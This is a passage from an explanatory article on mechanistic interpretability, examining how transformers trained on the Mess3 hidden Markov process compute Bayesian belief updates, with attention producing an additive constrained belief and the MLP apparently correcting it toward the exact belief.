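# Do MLP layers carry out the belief updates in transformers trained on hidden Markov processes?

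## Hidden Markov processes, beliefs and the parts of a transformer layer

A hidden Markov process moves randomly among a fixed set of hidden states and emits a visible symbol, or token, at each move. To predict the next token, an observer has to infer the current state from the tokens so far. Those tokens rarely determine the state, so the best an observer can do is assign each state a probability and update the probabilities after every token. These probabilities are the observer's belief. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, can learn to predict such processes from samples alone, and since 2024 several research groups have recovered the belief from the networks' internal activations.

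To update a belief exactly, the observer multiplies each state's probability by a number that depends on the new token, then divides every result by the total so that the probabilities again add up to one. A transformer uses attention to move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and attention mostly adds, since its output is a weighted sum. The obvious candidate for the multiplication and division is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network inside every transformer layer, but it is not the only one. A trained network might also compute an approximation that needs less multiplication and division than the exact rule.

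### Mess3, a process with three hidden states

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses processes that emit a token on every transition between states. It describes each process with one matrix T(z) for each token z. The entry in row i and column j of T(z) is the probability that a process in state i emits z and moves to state j. Summing the matrices over all tokens gives the transition matrix T, whose rows each add to one.

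Much of the experimental work uses a process named Mess3, which has three states (1, 2 and 3) and three tokens (A, B and C). Token A corresponds to state 1, B to 2 and C to 3. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) describes the process using two parameters, x and α. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x and stays where it is with probability 1 − 2x. It then emits the token of the state it ends up in with probability α, and each of the other two tokens with probability (1 − α)/2.

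Shai and colleagues set α = 0.85 and x = 0.05. The matrix T(A) is then:

| | to state 1 | to state 2 | to state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from state 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| from state 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| from state 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

The entry 0.765 is 0.9 × 0.85, the probability of staying in state 1 times the probability of then emitting the matching token. Relabelling gives the matrices for B and C. The sum of each row is the probability that a process in that state emits A next, which is 0.7725 for state 1 and 0.11375 each for states 2 and 3.

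With these settings the process stays in a state for ten steps on average, so its output is mostly runs of one token with occasional strays. A stray B in a run of As may be noise or may mark a change of state. An observer can't tell which when the B first appears, so the right response is to shift some probability from state 1 to state 2 and wait for more tokens.

### Beliefs and the belief simplex

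The belief is the probability distribution over the hidden states given the tokens seen so far. In Mess3, it starts at one third for each state, the long-run share of time the process spends there. If the first token is A, the belief becomes 0.85 for state 1 and 0.075 for each of the other two.

The set of all possible beliefs is called the belief simplex, and for three states it is a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, the centre represents equal probabilities, and a point's distance from an edge gives the probability of the state at the opposite corner. Each new token moves the belief to another point in the triangle. The beliefs reached by all possible Mess3 sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, because each token applies one of the same few update rules to the previous belief.

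Why should a good predictor need the belief? Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, start from the fact that the hidden state contains everything the past can contribute to the prediction. An observer who knew the state could forget all earlier tokens. An observer who does not know it can do no better than average the predictions of the different states, weighting each by its probability. For Mess3 at the settings above, if p is the probability of state 1, this average comes to

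P(next token is A) = 0.11375 + 0.65875 p.

In Mess3, two contexts that end in the same token can lead to different predictions. After A, A, state 1 has probability 0.975 in the belief, and the probability of another A is 0.756. After B, A, the belief is much less certain (0.593 for state 1, 0.355 for state 2 and 0.052 for state 3), and the probability of another A is 0.504. A predictor that used only the last token would make the same prediction in both cases. A longer fixed window would reduce the error but not remove it, because Mess3 has what Shai and colleagues call infinite Markov order, meaning that no finite number of recent tokens contains all the information relevant to the next one.

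The belief can also contain more than the next-token forecast. Shai and colleagues illustrate this with a process that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who has seen only the tokens 0, 1 knows that the random bit comes next. One who has seen only 1, 0 cannot tell whether the 0 was the fixed one or the random one. Both observers should give 0 and 1 equal odds for the next token, but they should make different predictions for the token after it. A network that treated the two beliefs as the same would still predict the next token correctly, but would do worse on the following one.

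### What one transformer layer computes

A transformer first converts each token into an embedding, a vector that also includes information about the token's position. The network then keeps one running vector for each position, called the residual stream. Every attention layer and every MLP takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) organise their textbook account of the architecture in *Speech and Language Processing* around the residual stream. A standard transformer layer consists of attention followed by an MLP, with a normalization step before each. In a one-layer network, Piotrowski and colleagues distinguish the intermediate activations (the residual stream after attention but before the MLP) from the final activations (the residual stream after the MLP).

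**Attention** is the only part that moves information between positions. At a position d it computes

c(d) = Σ w(d, s) v(s), summed over all positions s up to and including d,

and adds c(d) to the residual stream. The value vector v(s) is a linear function of the vector at position s. The weight w(d, s) comes from a comparison. One linear map turns the vector at d into a query, another turns the vector at s into a key, and the inner product of the two, divided by a constant, is the score of s. A softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. A layer may run several such computations, or heads, side by side.

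These weights are the reason for the "mostly" in "attention mostly adds". They depend on the content of the vectors, so the product w(d, s) v(s) multiplies one function of the input by another. If a trained head's weights depend only on the distance between positions, this multiplication is absent and each past token contributes a separate term to a sum. The weights are positive and add up to one, but they are a distribution over earlier positions and not a belief, which is a distribution over hidden states. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) notes that attention weights resemble Bayesian posterior weights and cautions that the resemblance does not make them posterior weights.

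**The MLP** works on one position at a time, with the same weights at every position. Writing h for its input, it computes

MLP(h) = W₂ g(W₁h + b₁) + b₂,

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constant vectors, and g is a nonlinear function of a single number, which the network applies to each entry separately. Without g the two linear maps would collapse into one. Usually W₁ maps into a wider space and W₂ maps back; in the Mess3 network of Shai and colleagues the widths are 64, 256 and 64. Since an MLP has no access to other positions, it can combine evidence from two tokens only after attention has brought that evidence to the same place.

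Two choices of g matter here, ReLU and GELU. ReLU(u) = max(0, u) sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its graph is two straight lines with a kink at zero. GELU(u) = uΦ(u), where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal, has nearly the same graph but bends smoothly. It equals about 0.84 at u = 1 and about −0.16 at u = −1. Neither function multiplies two inputs, so an MLP that multiplies has to build the product by combining the outputs of many units.

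**Layer normalization** rescales the vector before it enters attention or the MLP. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies by learned scale factors and adds learned offsets (University of Toronto lecture slides, 2026). Layer normalization and the softmax both divide by quantities that depend on the input, and both do so outside the MLP. The need to normalize the belief therefore does not by itself show that the MLP does it.

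The network's last linear map, the unembedding, turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts all the weights so that these probabilities fit the tokens that actually come next. Training never gives the network the hidden states or beliefs.

### The belief in the residual stream

Researchers usually use a linear probe to find a known quantity, here the belief b, in a network's activations. They collect the activations a and the true b for each input, then fit a matrix W and a constant vector c to minimize the mean squared error between Wa + c and b. The remaining error is the probe error. A low probe error means that a linear map can extract the belief from the activations.

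Shai and colleagues applied this method to a transformer they had trained on Mess3, with four layers, one attention head per layer, ReLU activations and a context of ten tokens. They ran all possible input sequences through it, computed the exact belief for each, and fitted a probe to the residual stream after the last layer. The probe found a plane in the 64-dimensional space on which the activations reproduced the fractal of Mess3 beliefs in fine detail. The fractal became gradually sharper during training. It also appeared when they fitted the probe on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the probe mapped every point to the centre of the triangle, so regression does not produce the fractal from just any sufficiently large set of vectors.

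In Mess3, beliefs and next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other, because the equation above for the next-token probability can be solved for p, and the same holds for the other two states. Balcells and colleagues point out that a linear probe therefore cannot distinguish which of the two a network represents. Any network that predicts Mess3 well must have the belief information at its last layer, so finding it there is less surprising than the picture suggests. However, theory did not guarantee that the information would be represented linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that perfectly predicts RRXOR, a process that emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or, without representing beliefs linearly.

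Later work has repeated and qualified the finding. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on the same process for ten times as many steps, and the probe error kept falling smoothly. In a single run ten times longer still, the error eventually rose and began to level off. One explanation Farrugia-Roberts offers is that a finite transformer cannot express the exact belief and converges on an approximation. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), probes could decode beliefs from trained transformers, but not reliably better than from an untrained one, which raises a doubt about probing itself.

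Interventions give better evidence than a low probe error that the network uses what the probe finds. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, intervened on the network that Shai and colleagues had trained. Changing its activations along the directions of an ordinary least-squares probe had almost no effect on the predictions. A probe with a penalty on large weights gave a visibly distorted triangle, but changes along its directions moved the predictions mostly as the theory requires. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on pairs of coupled processes, including one pair with a variant of Mess3. For that pair, replacing one belief in the residual stream with another moved the predictions about 98 percent of the way to those that follow from the new belief, although not every process they tried could be steered this well. Balcells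 and colleagues obtained comparable effects in open language models, where the process appeared only in the prompt.

I would be wrong to read any of this as evidence about the update.

Overwriting a finished belief tests how later parts of the network use it, but doesn't show which part computed it. In 2024, Shai and colleagues wrote that their results suggested the network uses these representations for some form of Bayesian updating, but "we did not directly test this". They also did not yet know whether such networks develop a circuit that carries out the updates.

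## What a single belief update computes

To look for a circuit that updates beliefs, one first needs an exact account of what the circuit would have to compute. Write η for the belief before a token arrives, as a row of probabilities, and η′ for the belief after token z. The update rule, as Shai and colleagues state it, is

η′ = ηT(z) / (ηT(z)1),

where 1 is a column of ones, so that multiplying by it adds up the entries. Entry j of the numerator is the probability, given the earlier tokens, that the process emits z and ends up in state j. The denominator, the normalizer, is the sum of these entries. It equals the probability that the observer gave to z just before seeing it.

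The rule holds for any hidden Markov process. In Mess3 it splits into three simpler steps, because the token depends only on the state the process moves to.

### Three steps

Let ℓ(z) be the likelihood vector of token z, whose entry j is the probability that a process arriving in state j emits z. In Mess3 the entry of T(z) in row i and column j is then the probability of moving from i to j times entry j of ℓ(z). The second factor does not depend on i, so it comes out of the sum over starting states:

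ηT(z) = (ηT) ⊙ ℓ(z),

where ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The update therefore runs as follows.

1. Multiply the belief by the transition matrix T. The result, ηT, is the observer's belief about where the process has moved, before taking the new token into account.
2. Multiply each entry of ηT by the matching entry of ℓ(z).
3. Divide by the sum of the three products.

The second and third steps are Bayes' rule, with ηT as the prior.

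The likelihood vector is easy to confuse with the row sums of T(z), which are conditional on the state before the move. *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2017), which uses the name "mess3", lists the emission probabilities as conditional on the current state. Its matrices show that this means the state the process has just entered.

The example below uses α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, the settings at which Piotrowski and colleagues examined a trained network most closely. The process stays in its state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. The likelihood vectors are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for A, (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for B and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) for C. In Mess3, the first step changes a state's probability from p before the move to 0.7p + 0.15(1 − p) after it, which equals 0.15 + 0.55p. The 0.55 is the decay factor ζ = 1 − 3x,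 so the step moves the belief 45 percent of the way to the centre of the triangle.

Suppose the observer starts from the uniform belief and sees an A, then either a second A or a B.

| | first token A | second token A | second token B instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| belief before, η | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
| after the transition, ηT | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.48, 0.26, 0.26) | (0.48, 0.26, 0.26) |
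| likelihood vector, ℓ(z) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) |
| products | (0.2, 0.067, 0.067) | (0.288, 0.052, 0.052) | (0.096, 0.156, 0.052) |
| normalizer | 0.333 | 0.392 | 0.304 |
| belief after, η′ | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.735, 0.133, 0.133) | (0.316, 0.513, 0.171) |

The transition leaves the uniform belief unchanged, so the first token's likelihood vector becomes the belief. A second A raises the probability of state 1 by less than the first did. If the As continue, this probability levels off at 9/11, or about 0.818. At that point, each transition lowers it to 0.6 and the next A raises it back to 9/11. If the second token were C, the normalizer would be 0.304, the same as for B. The normalizers for the three possible second tokens add up to one because they are the predicted probabilities of those tokens.

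The order of the tokens matters. A then B gives (0.316, 0.513, 0.171), while B then A gives (0.513, 0.316, 0.171). The observer sees the same two tokens in both cases, but the process has had one more chance to change state since the first token than since the second.

Not every process allows this split. *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2020) discusses a two-state source that emits a triangle when it stays in its first state and a square when it moves there from the second. The probability of a square on arrival in the first state therefore depends on the previous state, so no single likelihood vector can represent it. The update rule still holds, but the token acts on pairs of old and new states. Treating each pair as a state recovers the three steps but makes the belief larger.

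### Where the update is nonlinear

Whether the numerator is linear depends on what counts as an input. For a fixed token, T(z) is a fixed matrix and ηT(z) is a linear function of the belief. The only nonlinear operation left is the division. In the example, if p is the probability of state 1 before the update, an A changes it to

p′ = (0.09 + 0.33p) / (0.26 + 0.22p).

The numerator and denominator are both linear in p, but their ratio is nonlinear. Its slope is 0.84 at p = 1/11 and 0.34 at p = 9/11, so the same small difference in prior belief changes the updated belief more when the observer had thought state 1 unlikely.

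Averaging two beliefs also shows the effect of the division. An observer certain of state 1 who then sees an A has belief (0.875, 0.063, 0.063), and one certain of state 2 has (0.346, 0.538, 0.115). A third observer starts halfway between them, at (0.5, 0.5, 0), and also sees an A. If the update were linear, this observer would end up halfway between their updated beliefs, with probability 0.611 for state 1. The correct value is 0.689, because the two updated beliefs are weighted by the probabilities the first two observers had given to A, 0.48 and 0.26.

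The update can also leave the division until the end of the sequence. Shai and colleagues also write the belief after a whole sequence as the starting belief times the matrices of all its tokens, divided once by the sum of the resulting vector's entries. For A then B, the undivided vector after A is (0.2, 0.067, 0.067). Applying the transition gives (0.16, 0.087, 0.087), and multiplying by the likelihoods of B gives (0.032, 0.052, 0.017). These entries sum to 0.101, the probability of seeing A and then B, and dividing by that sum gives the same (0.316, 0.513, 0.171) as before. An exact method needs only one division for each belief it reports, although the undivided numbers keep shrinking as the sequence grows.

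The multiplications are harder to postpone. A network also takes the token as an input, and the same weights must handle all three tokens. Suppose the embedding represents the token as (1, 0, 0) for A, (0, 1, 0) for B and (0, 0, 1) for C. The likelihood vector is then a linear function of the token, and ηT is a linear function of the belief. Each entry of the numerator is the product of the corresponding entries of these two vectors, so it is linear in either input when the other is fixed, but not in both together.

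Such a product cannot be written as a function of the token plus a function of the belief. After the transition, an observer who has seen an A gives state 1 a probability of 0.48, and one who has seen a B gives it 0.26. If the next token is A, their numerators for state 1 are 0.288 and 0.156, a difference of 0.132. If it is B, they are 0.096 and 0.052, a difference of 0.044. With a sum, the difference would be the same for both tokens.

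The division then removes most of this discrepancy. After it, the two observers' beliefs differ by 0.222 if the next token is A (0.735 against 0.513) and by 0.183 if it is B (0.316 against 0.133). These differences are much closer than three to one, but they are still unequal, so the exact update is not additive. Because they are close, adding a separate correction for each token can approximate the exact update. For A, A, this gives (0.747, 0.127, 0.127), while the exact belief is (0.735, 0.133, 0.133). A test of whether a network multiplies and divides has to be precise enough to tell such values apart.

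### Why the beliefs form a fractal

Each of the three Mess3 tokens applies its own map to the belief triangle. Jurgens and Crutchfield point out that this makes belief updating an iterated function system, a standard way to construct fractals by repeatedly applying a few maps in every order. The system is "place-dependent" because the probability of each map depends on the current point. After a first A, for example, the maps for A, B and C have probabilities 0.392, 0.304 and 0.304. As long as none of the map probabilities is zero, they affect how often the process visits each part of the fractal but not the fractal's shape.

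The maps produce a fractal if they are contractions, meaning that each one brings any two points closer together by at least some fixed factor. This is awkward to check using ordinary distance, because the division stretches some parts of the triangle relative to others. Jurgens and Crutchfield instead use a distance based on odds, together with a theorem that Garrett Birkhoff proved in 1957. The distance between two beliefs is the logarithm of the largest factor by which they disagree on the odds between any pair of states.

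In the example, an observer who has seen an A gives odds of 3 to 1 for state 1 against state 2, and one who has seen a B gives 1 to 3, so their odds differ by a factor of 9. The transition brings the odds to 1.85 to 1 and 1 to 1.85, which differ by a factor of 3.4. If both observers then see an A, the likelihoods multiply both odds by 3 and the division leaves the odds unchanged, so the factor between them remains 3.4. The transition therefore accounts for the entire fall in distance, from 2.20 to 1.23.

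The same holds in general. For Mess3, Birkhoff's formula bounds the contraction per token by (0.7 − 0.15)/(0.7 + 0.15), or about 0.65, which does not depend on α. Old evidence fades because the hidden state may have changed, which the linear step of the update accounts for. The multiplication and division add new evidence without causing any of this forgetting.

The fractal can be built from a triangle whose corners are the three beliefs that long runs of A, of B and of C approach, which are (0.818, 0.091, 0.091) and its two rearrangements. A belief that starts at the centre never leaves this triangle. The map for A sends straight lines to straight lines, so it turns the triangle into a smaller one, with corners at (0.818, 0.091, 0.091), (0.429, 0.429, 0.143) and (0.429, 0.143, 0.429). The maps for B and C do the same at the other two corners. Applying all three maps to the three small triangles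 gives nine smaller ones, then 27, and so on. The limit is the fractal, which is made up of three distorted copies of itself, one for each token.

A belief's position in this set encodes the sequence that led to it. The newest token determines which of the three largest copies contains the belief. The token before it determines which smaller copy within that one, and each earlier token determines the position at a finer scale. A predictor that confused two sequences differing only in their tenth-from-last token would blur the fractal at a very small scale and lose little accuracy.

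At these settings the copies for A and B meet at exactly one point, (0.429, 0.429, 0.143). A long run of Bs followed by one A leads there, and so does a long run of As followed by one B. In both cases the last token exactly cancels the advantage that the run built up. Marzen and Crutchfield plotted the set for the same α and x, using about 2.4 million beliefs, the number of sequences of up to 13 tokens.

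The set of beliefs looks quite different at other settings of α and x. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) surveyed the whole range in *Divergent Predictive States*. At x = 1/3, the transition sends every belief to the centre, so each map is constant and only three beliefs remain, one for each possible last token. At α = 1/3, the tokens carry no information, so the three maps coincide and the belief never leaves the centre. When x is below 0.15, the copies overlap for many values of α. They overlap at x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, the settings Shai and colleagues used, where state 2 is still more likely than state 1 after a long run of Bs followed by one A.

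If the maps were affine (a linear map plus a constant shift), each would shrink every part of the triangle in the same way. For example, three maps that each move every belief halfway to a different corner produce the Sierpiński triangle, in which three half-size copies surround an empty triangle at every scale. Its fractal dimension, a measure of how densely a set fills the plane, is about 1.585, between 1 for a curve and 2 for a solid area. A stronger pull towards the corners would separate the copies, leaving only disconnected points, while a weaker pull would make them overlap.

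For Mess3 at α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, Marzen and Crutchfield estimated the set's dimension at about 1.8 by counting the boxes it touches. This is probably too high, because their smallest boxes were still 1/300 of a unit wide and the three copies cover only 63 percent of the outer triangle, compared with 75 percent for Sierpiński's triangle.

Jurgens and Crutchfield construct a hidden Markov process whose beliefs form an exact Sierpiński triangle. They give each token probability 1/3 whatever the belief. The update divides by this probability, so its normalizer is constant and the maps are linear. But because the prediction never depends on the belief, a network trained on this process would not need to track the belief to predict well. In Mess3 the prediction does depend on the belief, so an exact update cannot replace the normalizer with a constant.

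## What attention hands to the MLP

In the exact update, each belief depends on the one before it, so ten tokens take ten updates in a row. A transformer layer processes all positions at once, and the first attention layer receives only the embeddings of the ten tokens, not the nine earlier beliefs. To find out what attention computes instead, Piotrowski and colleagues trained single-layer networks, which have only one MLP between attention and the prediction.

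### The one-layer experiments

They trained a separate network for each pair of α and x in a sweep. Each network had a 64-dimensional residual stream, a 256-unit MLP, learned positional embeddings and one or two attention heads, and trained on about 15 million tokens. They then ran every sequence of up to ten tokens (including 59,049 of length ten) through the networks and recorded the activations before and after the MLP.

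The activations were examined with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Unlike a linear probe, PCA doesn't use the true beliefs, so any resemblance to them can't come from fitting. At α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, two directions account for 89 percent of the variance in the intermediate activations, and a third brings the total to 98.6 percent. Along these directions, the intermediate activations form a fractal that differs from the fractal of exact beliefs, which appears only after the MLP.

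At this setting, the attention head's weights hardly depend on which tokens are in the sequence. They fall off with distance, roughly in proportion to ζⁿ for a token n steps back, where ζ = 1 − 3x is 0.55. The value vectors form three clusters, one for each token, at the corners of a triangle. The head therefore only adds up vectors, with each vector's direction set by the token and its weight set by the token's distance.

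### The constrained belief

The rate ζⁿ follows from a restricted version of the inference problem, in which an observer must work out the effect of each past token separately, as if it were the only one, and then add up the effects.

With no tokens at all, the belief is the stationary distribution π, which is uniform in Mess3, and a single token changes it to that token's likelihood vector. The correction due to an A at α = 0.6 is therefore

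c(A) = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) − π = (0.267, −0.133, −0.133).

If the A came n steps ago, the process has since had n chances to change state, so the correction has to pass through the transition matrix n times. In Mess3 each pass shrinks a belief's distance from the centre by the factor ζ, so it multiplies the correction by ζ. Adding up all the corrections gives the constrained belief:

π + Σ ζⁿ c(zₙ), summed over n from 0 to d − 1,

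where zₙ is the token n steps back and d is the number of tokens so far. For other processes the term for each token is πT(z)Tⁿ / (πT(z)1) − π, which is the probability of each current state given that token alone, minus its probability given nothing.

At α = 0.6 and x = 0.15 the sum stays fairly close to the exact belief:

| tokens | constrained belief | exact belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
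| A, A | (0.747, 0.127, 0.127) | (0.735, 0.133, 0.133) |
| A, B | (0.347, 0.527, 0.127) | (0.316, 0.513, 0.171) |
| A, A, A | (0.827, 0.086, 0.086) | (0.788, 0.106, 0.106) |
| a long run of As | (0.926, 0.037, 0.037) | (0.818, 0.091, 0.091) |

The two approximations for two tokens have the same third entry, 0.127, because in the sum every token other than C lowers state 3 by a fixed amount, regardless of the other tokens. In the exact belief, an A and a B partly weaken each other as evidence, which leaves state 3 at 0.171. The sum also overstates the effect of repetition, because it adds the full effect of each new A even when earlier ones have already made state 1 likely.

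The constrained belief can also be computed one token at a time, by moving the previous value 45 percent of the way to the centre and adding c(z). Each token's map is then affine, so the resulting fractal is built like the Sierpiński triangle, but with three copies at 55 percent of full size instead of half. Copies that large overlap, whereas those in the exact belief's fractal only touch. After a long run of Bs and one A, the exact belief is tied between states 1 and 2, but the constrained belief favours state 2 by 0.526 to 0.437. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the overlapping fractal closely matches the one in the intermediate activations.

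Their main text gives a shorter form of the formula, which they present as equivalent for Mess3, but it produces a different result. It divides each row of T(z) by its sum before applying π. The rows of the divided matrix are the updated beliefs of three observers who were each certain of a different starting state. Applying π averages these beliefs equally instead of weighting each by the probability that observer assigned to the token. After a single A, the shorter form puts state 1 at 0.522 instead of the exact 0.6, even though a single token requires no approximation. After A, A, it gives 0.626 instead of 0.747.

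The error doesn't affect their comparison. Because Mess3 is symmetric, the shorter form multiplies every correction by the same number, 0.709 at these settings, so it shrinks the whole fractal towards the centre without changing its shape. A common scale doesn't affect a comparison of shapes or how well a linear map fits. The error does affect whether the entries are probabilities, so all constrained beliefs given here use the longer form.

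### How one head produces the sum

Softmax makes the attention weights at each position sum to one, but the factors 1, ζ, ζ², … sum to more than one, and their total grows with sequence length. The sizes of the value vectors have to compensate.

Piotrowski and colleagues matched the terms of the constrained belief to those of the attention sum and derived what an attention head would have to do. The weight on an earlier token should shrink by a factor of ζ each time the current position moves forward one step. Value vectors for the same token should be parallel at every position. The length of each value vector should be inversely proportional to the weight its token receives from the next position.

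In one example that meets all these conditions, ζ = 0.55 and the embeddings sit at the centre of the triangle, so they contribute nothing themselves. Every value vector is 2.22 times its token's correction, except at the first position, where it equals the correction. At the fourth position, the attention weights from the newest token to the oldest are 0.450, 0.248, 0.136 and 0.166, which sum to one. Multiplying each weight by its value vector's factor, 2.22 or 1, gives 1, 0.55, 0.303 and 0.166, the first four powers of ζ starting from ζ⁰. The first token's weight includes the share that would otherwise go to older tokens, and its shorter value vector cancels this excess.

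The trained network shows the same arrangement. The weight from the second position to the first is much larger than the weights between later neighbours, and the first value vector is correspondingly shorter. The embeddings cluster near the centre. Piotrowski and colleagues compared the predicted attention weights, value vectors and embeddings with the trained ones and found close agreement, except that the embeddings at the first two positions lie along the predicted lines but point the opposite way. The researchers do not know why. The predicted embedding is a token's correction minus the part the token supplies by attending to itself. When those two quantities are nearly equal, a small error in either could reverse the sign, but nobody has shown that this is the cause.

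A separate team found a similar division of labour with a different method. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer, one-head network of the same widths on another process with three states. They tested whether the activations after attention contain a list of the last n tokens or a separate indicator for each possible combination of n tokens. A linear readout through the list closely matched the best direct readout (their cosine similarity approached 0.95, where 1 means the same direction). The similarity for a readout through the combinations levelled off at about 0.76. This supports an additive representation, but less strongly than the gap suggests, because the similarity levelled off once the number of combinations exceeded the network's width of 64. A 64-dimensional vector cannot hold more than 64 independent indicators, however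 the network computes it.

### When one head is not enough

The account makes a sharper prediction for x above 1/3, where ζ is negative. The process is then less likely to stay in its current state than to move to either of the other two. At x = 0.5, the largest possible value, it changes state at every step and ζ is −0.5. An A is still evidence that the process is in state 1 at that moment, but it is evidence against state 1 one step later and weak evidence for it two steps later. At α = 0.6 the correction for state 1 goes from 0.267 to −0.133 to 0.067.

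A single head cannot produce this alternation. Its value vector for a past token stays the same at every later position, and its attention weights are never negative, so the head can scale a token's effect but not reverse it. Two heads can produce it if their value vectors point in opposite directions and one attends to tokens an even number of steps back while the other attends to tokens an odd number of steps back.

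Piotrowski and colleagues found that networks with one head trained at x = 0.5 predicted worse and formed an incomplete version of the belief fractal, even after the MLP. With two heads, the value vectors lay on opposite sides of the triangle, the combined attention weights alternated as ζⁿ requires, and the final activations closely matched the exact beliefs. Networks with one layer and two heads predicted well at all the settings the researchers tested.

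Extra heads can help for other reasons, and Dai and colleagues also saw slight gains from them, but the alternating pattern is harder to explain that way. In this architecture, the MLP needed a usable sum from attention and did not make up for a first step that attention could not perform.

### Where the account breaks down

Piotrowski and colleagues report that the match for the intermediate activations is best when α is between 0.2 and 0.6, and that deviations grow gradually outside that range. Simplex (2025), the research organisation where two of them work, also describes the fit as good but not perfect.

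The approximation is accurate when α is close to 1/3 because each token then changes the belief only slightly. The effects of two tokens nearly add, since the part of the update that depends on their combination is much smaller than either effect alone. With x fixed at 0.15 and α = 0.4, the constrained belief assigns 0.437 to state 1 after A, A, and the exact belief assigns 0.439. For α = 0.6, the constrained and exact values are 0.747 and 0.735. For α = 0.85, they are 1.134 and 0.948, so the constrained value is no longer a valid probability.

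The limits on α depend on x because corrections that fade slowly add up to a larger total. When ζ is positive, the constrained belief stays inside the belief simplex for every sequence only if α lies between 1/3 − x and 1/3 + 2x. At x = 0.15 these limits are 0.183 and 0.633, close to the range in which the account fits best. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the reported range is for the sweep as a whole and the deviations grow gradually. A network's activations also don't have to be probabilities, so the MLP could in principle take an entry above one as input and map it to the right belief.

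At x = 0.05 the upper limit on α is only 0.433, but Shai and colleagues used α = 0.85. The decay factor ζ is also 0.85 at this x, and two identical tokens in a row are enough to move the constrained belief outside the simplex. After A, A the constrained belief is (1.289, −0.145, −0.145), while the exact belief is (0.975, 0.013, 0.013).

Longer sequences show that the problem is more than one of scale. *Towards understanding the representation of belief state*, a walkthrough of the 2024 experiment, lists the exact beliefs for a sequence that begins C, C, C, B, B. After the three Cs, the exact probability of state 3 is 0.99, while the constrained value is 1.66. After the two Bs, the exact belief is 0.88 for state 2 and 0.11 for state 3, but the constrained belief still puts state 3 slightly ahead, by 0.816 to 0.809, and gives state 1 an entry of −0.625. The exact probability of state 3 was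 already close to 1 after two Cs, so the third C added little for the Bs to reverse. In the constrained sum, the third C counts as much as the first, apart from the decay.

For a network trained at such settings, weights that fall as ζⁿ may not be the best choice. The decay factor ζ depends only on how often the hidden state changes, but in the exact update, the discount on old evidence also depends on the tokens that followed it. In a long run of As at α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, each further A shrinks a small difference in the probability of state 1 to 0.34 of its previous size, well below ζ = 0.55. The less informative the tokens, the closer this fraction is to ζ. For a head that must use a single set of weights, faster decay may therefore work better when tokens are informative.

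Dai and colleagues found such a dependence. When they made the tokens less informative without changing the transitions, the trained head spread its attention over a longer stretch of the past. A rule based on ζⁿ alone predicts no change. They also report that the stretch grew when the transitions became more random, whereas the rule predicts that it would shrink. This second result is harder to interpret because they describe those processes as slower to forget their state, but their definitions imply the opposite.

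## How the MLP turns that sum into the correct belief

In the one-layer networks of Piotrowski and colleagues, the activations resemble the constrained beliefs before the MLP and closely match the exact beliefs after it. Only the MLP and any normalization of its input operate between these two points, so the MLP must make the correction in these networks. It acts on each position separately, so the vector at that position after attention must already contain all the information the correction requires.

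The researchers describe the MLP's map as "a continuous nonlinear warping" that stretches some regions and compresses others, and they observe that distinct regions remain well separated. They leave its mathematical form to future work. Their evidence for the match is a set of plots, for several values of α and x, that show the principal components of the activations next to the theoretical fractals. In some cases they rotated the components slightly to align them with the theory.

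### The principal components before and after

At α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, the leading components account for these shares of the variance:

| | one component | two components | three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| after attention | 46.5% | 88.9% | 98.6% |
| after the MLP | 49.5% | 76.8% | 98.1% |

The first two components account for less after the MLP than before it, and the third component's share rises from 9.7 to 21.3 percent, even though the belief triangle is flat and needs only two dimensions.

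Mess3 is symmetric in that relabelling the tokens relabels the states, so over all sequences the exact beliefs vary equally in every direction within the triangle. If the activations contained only an undistorted copy of the triangle, they would have two equal components. After attention, the two largest components are nearly equal, at 46.5 and 42.5 percent. After the MLP, the three largest are 49.5, 27.3 and 21.3 percent, so the second and third are now the closest pair. The largest may contain something other than the belief, although a network could also produce these figures by stretching the triangle in one direction.

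At α = 0.2 and x = 0.15, a single component accounts for 96.2 percent of the variance after the MLP, and the next two account for 2.1 and 1.2 percent. Piotrowski and colleagues do not identify what the first component contains. These percentages do not measure the accuracy of the final belief, because a component can have high variance without mattering for the belief.

### What the sum lacks after two tokens

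The correction the MLP has to make follows from the definitions. The formulas and numbers below are calculations, not measurements of a trained network.

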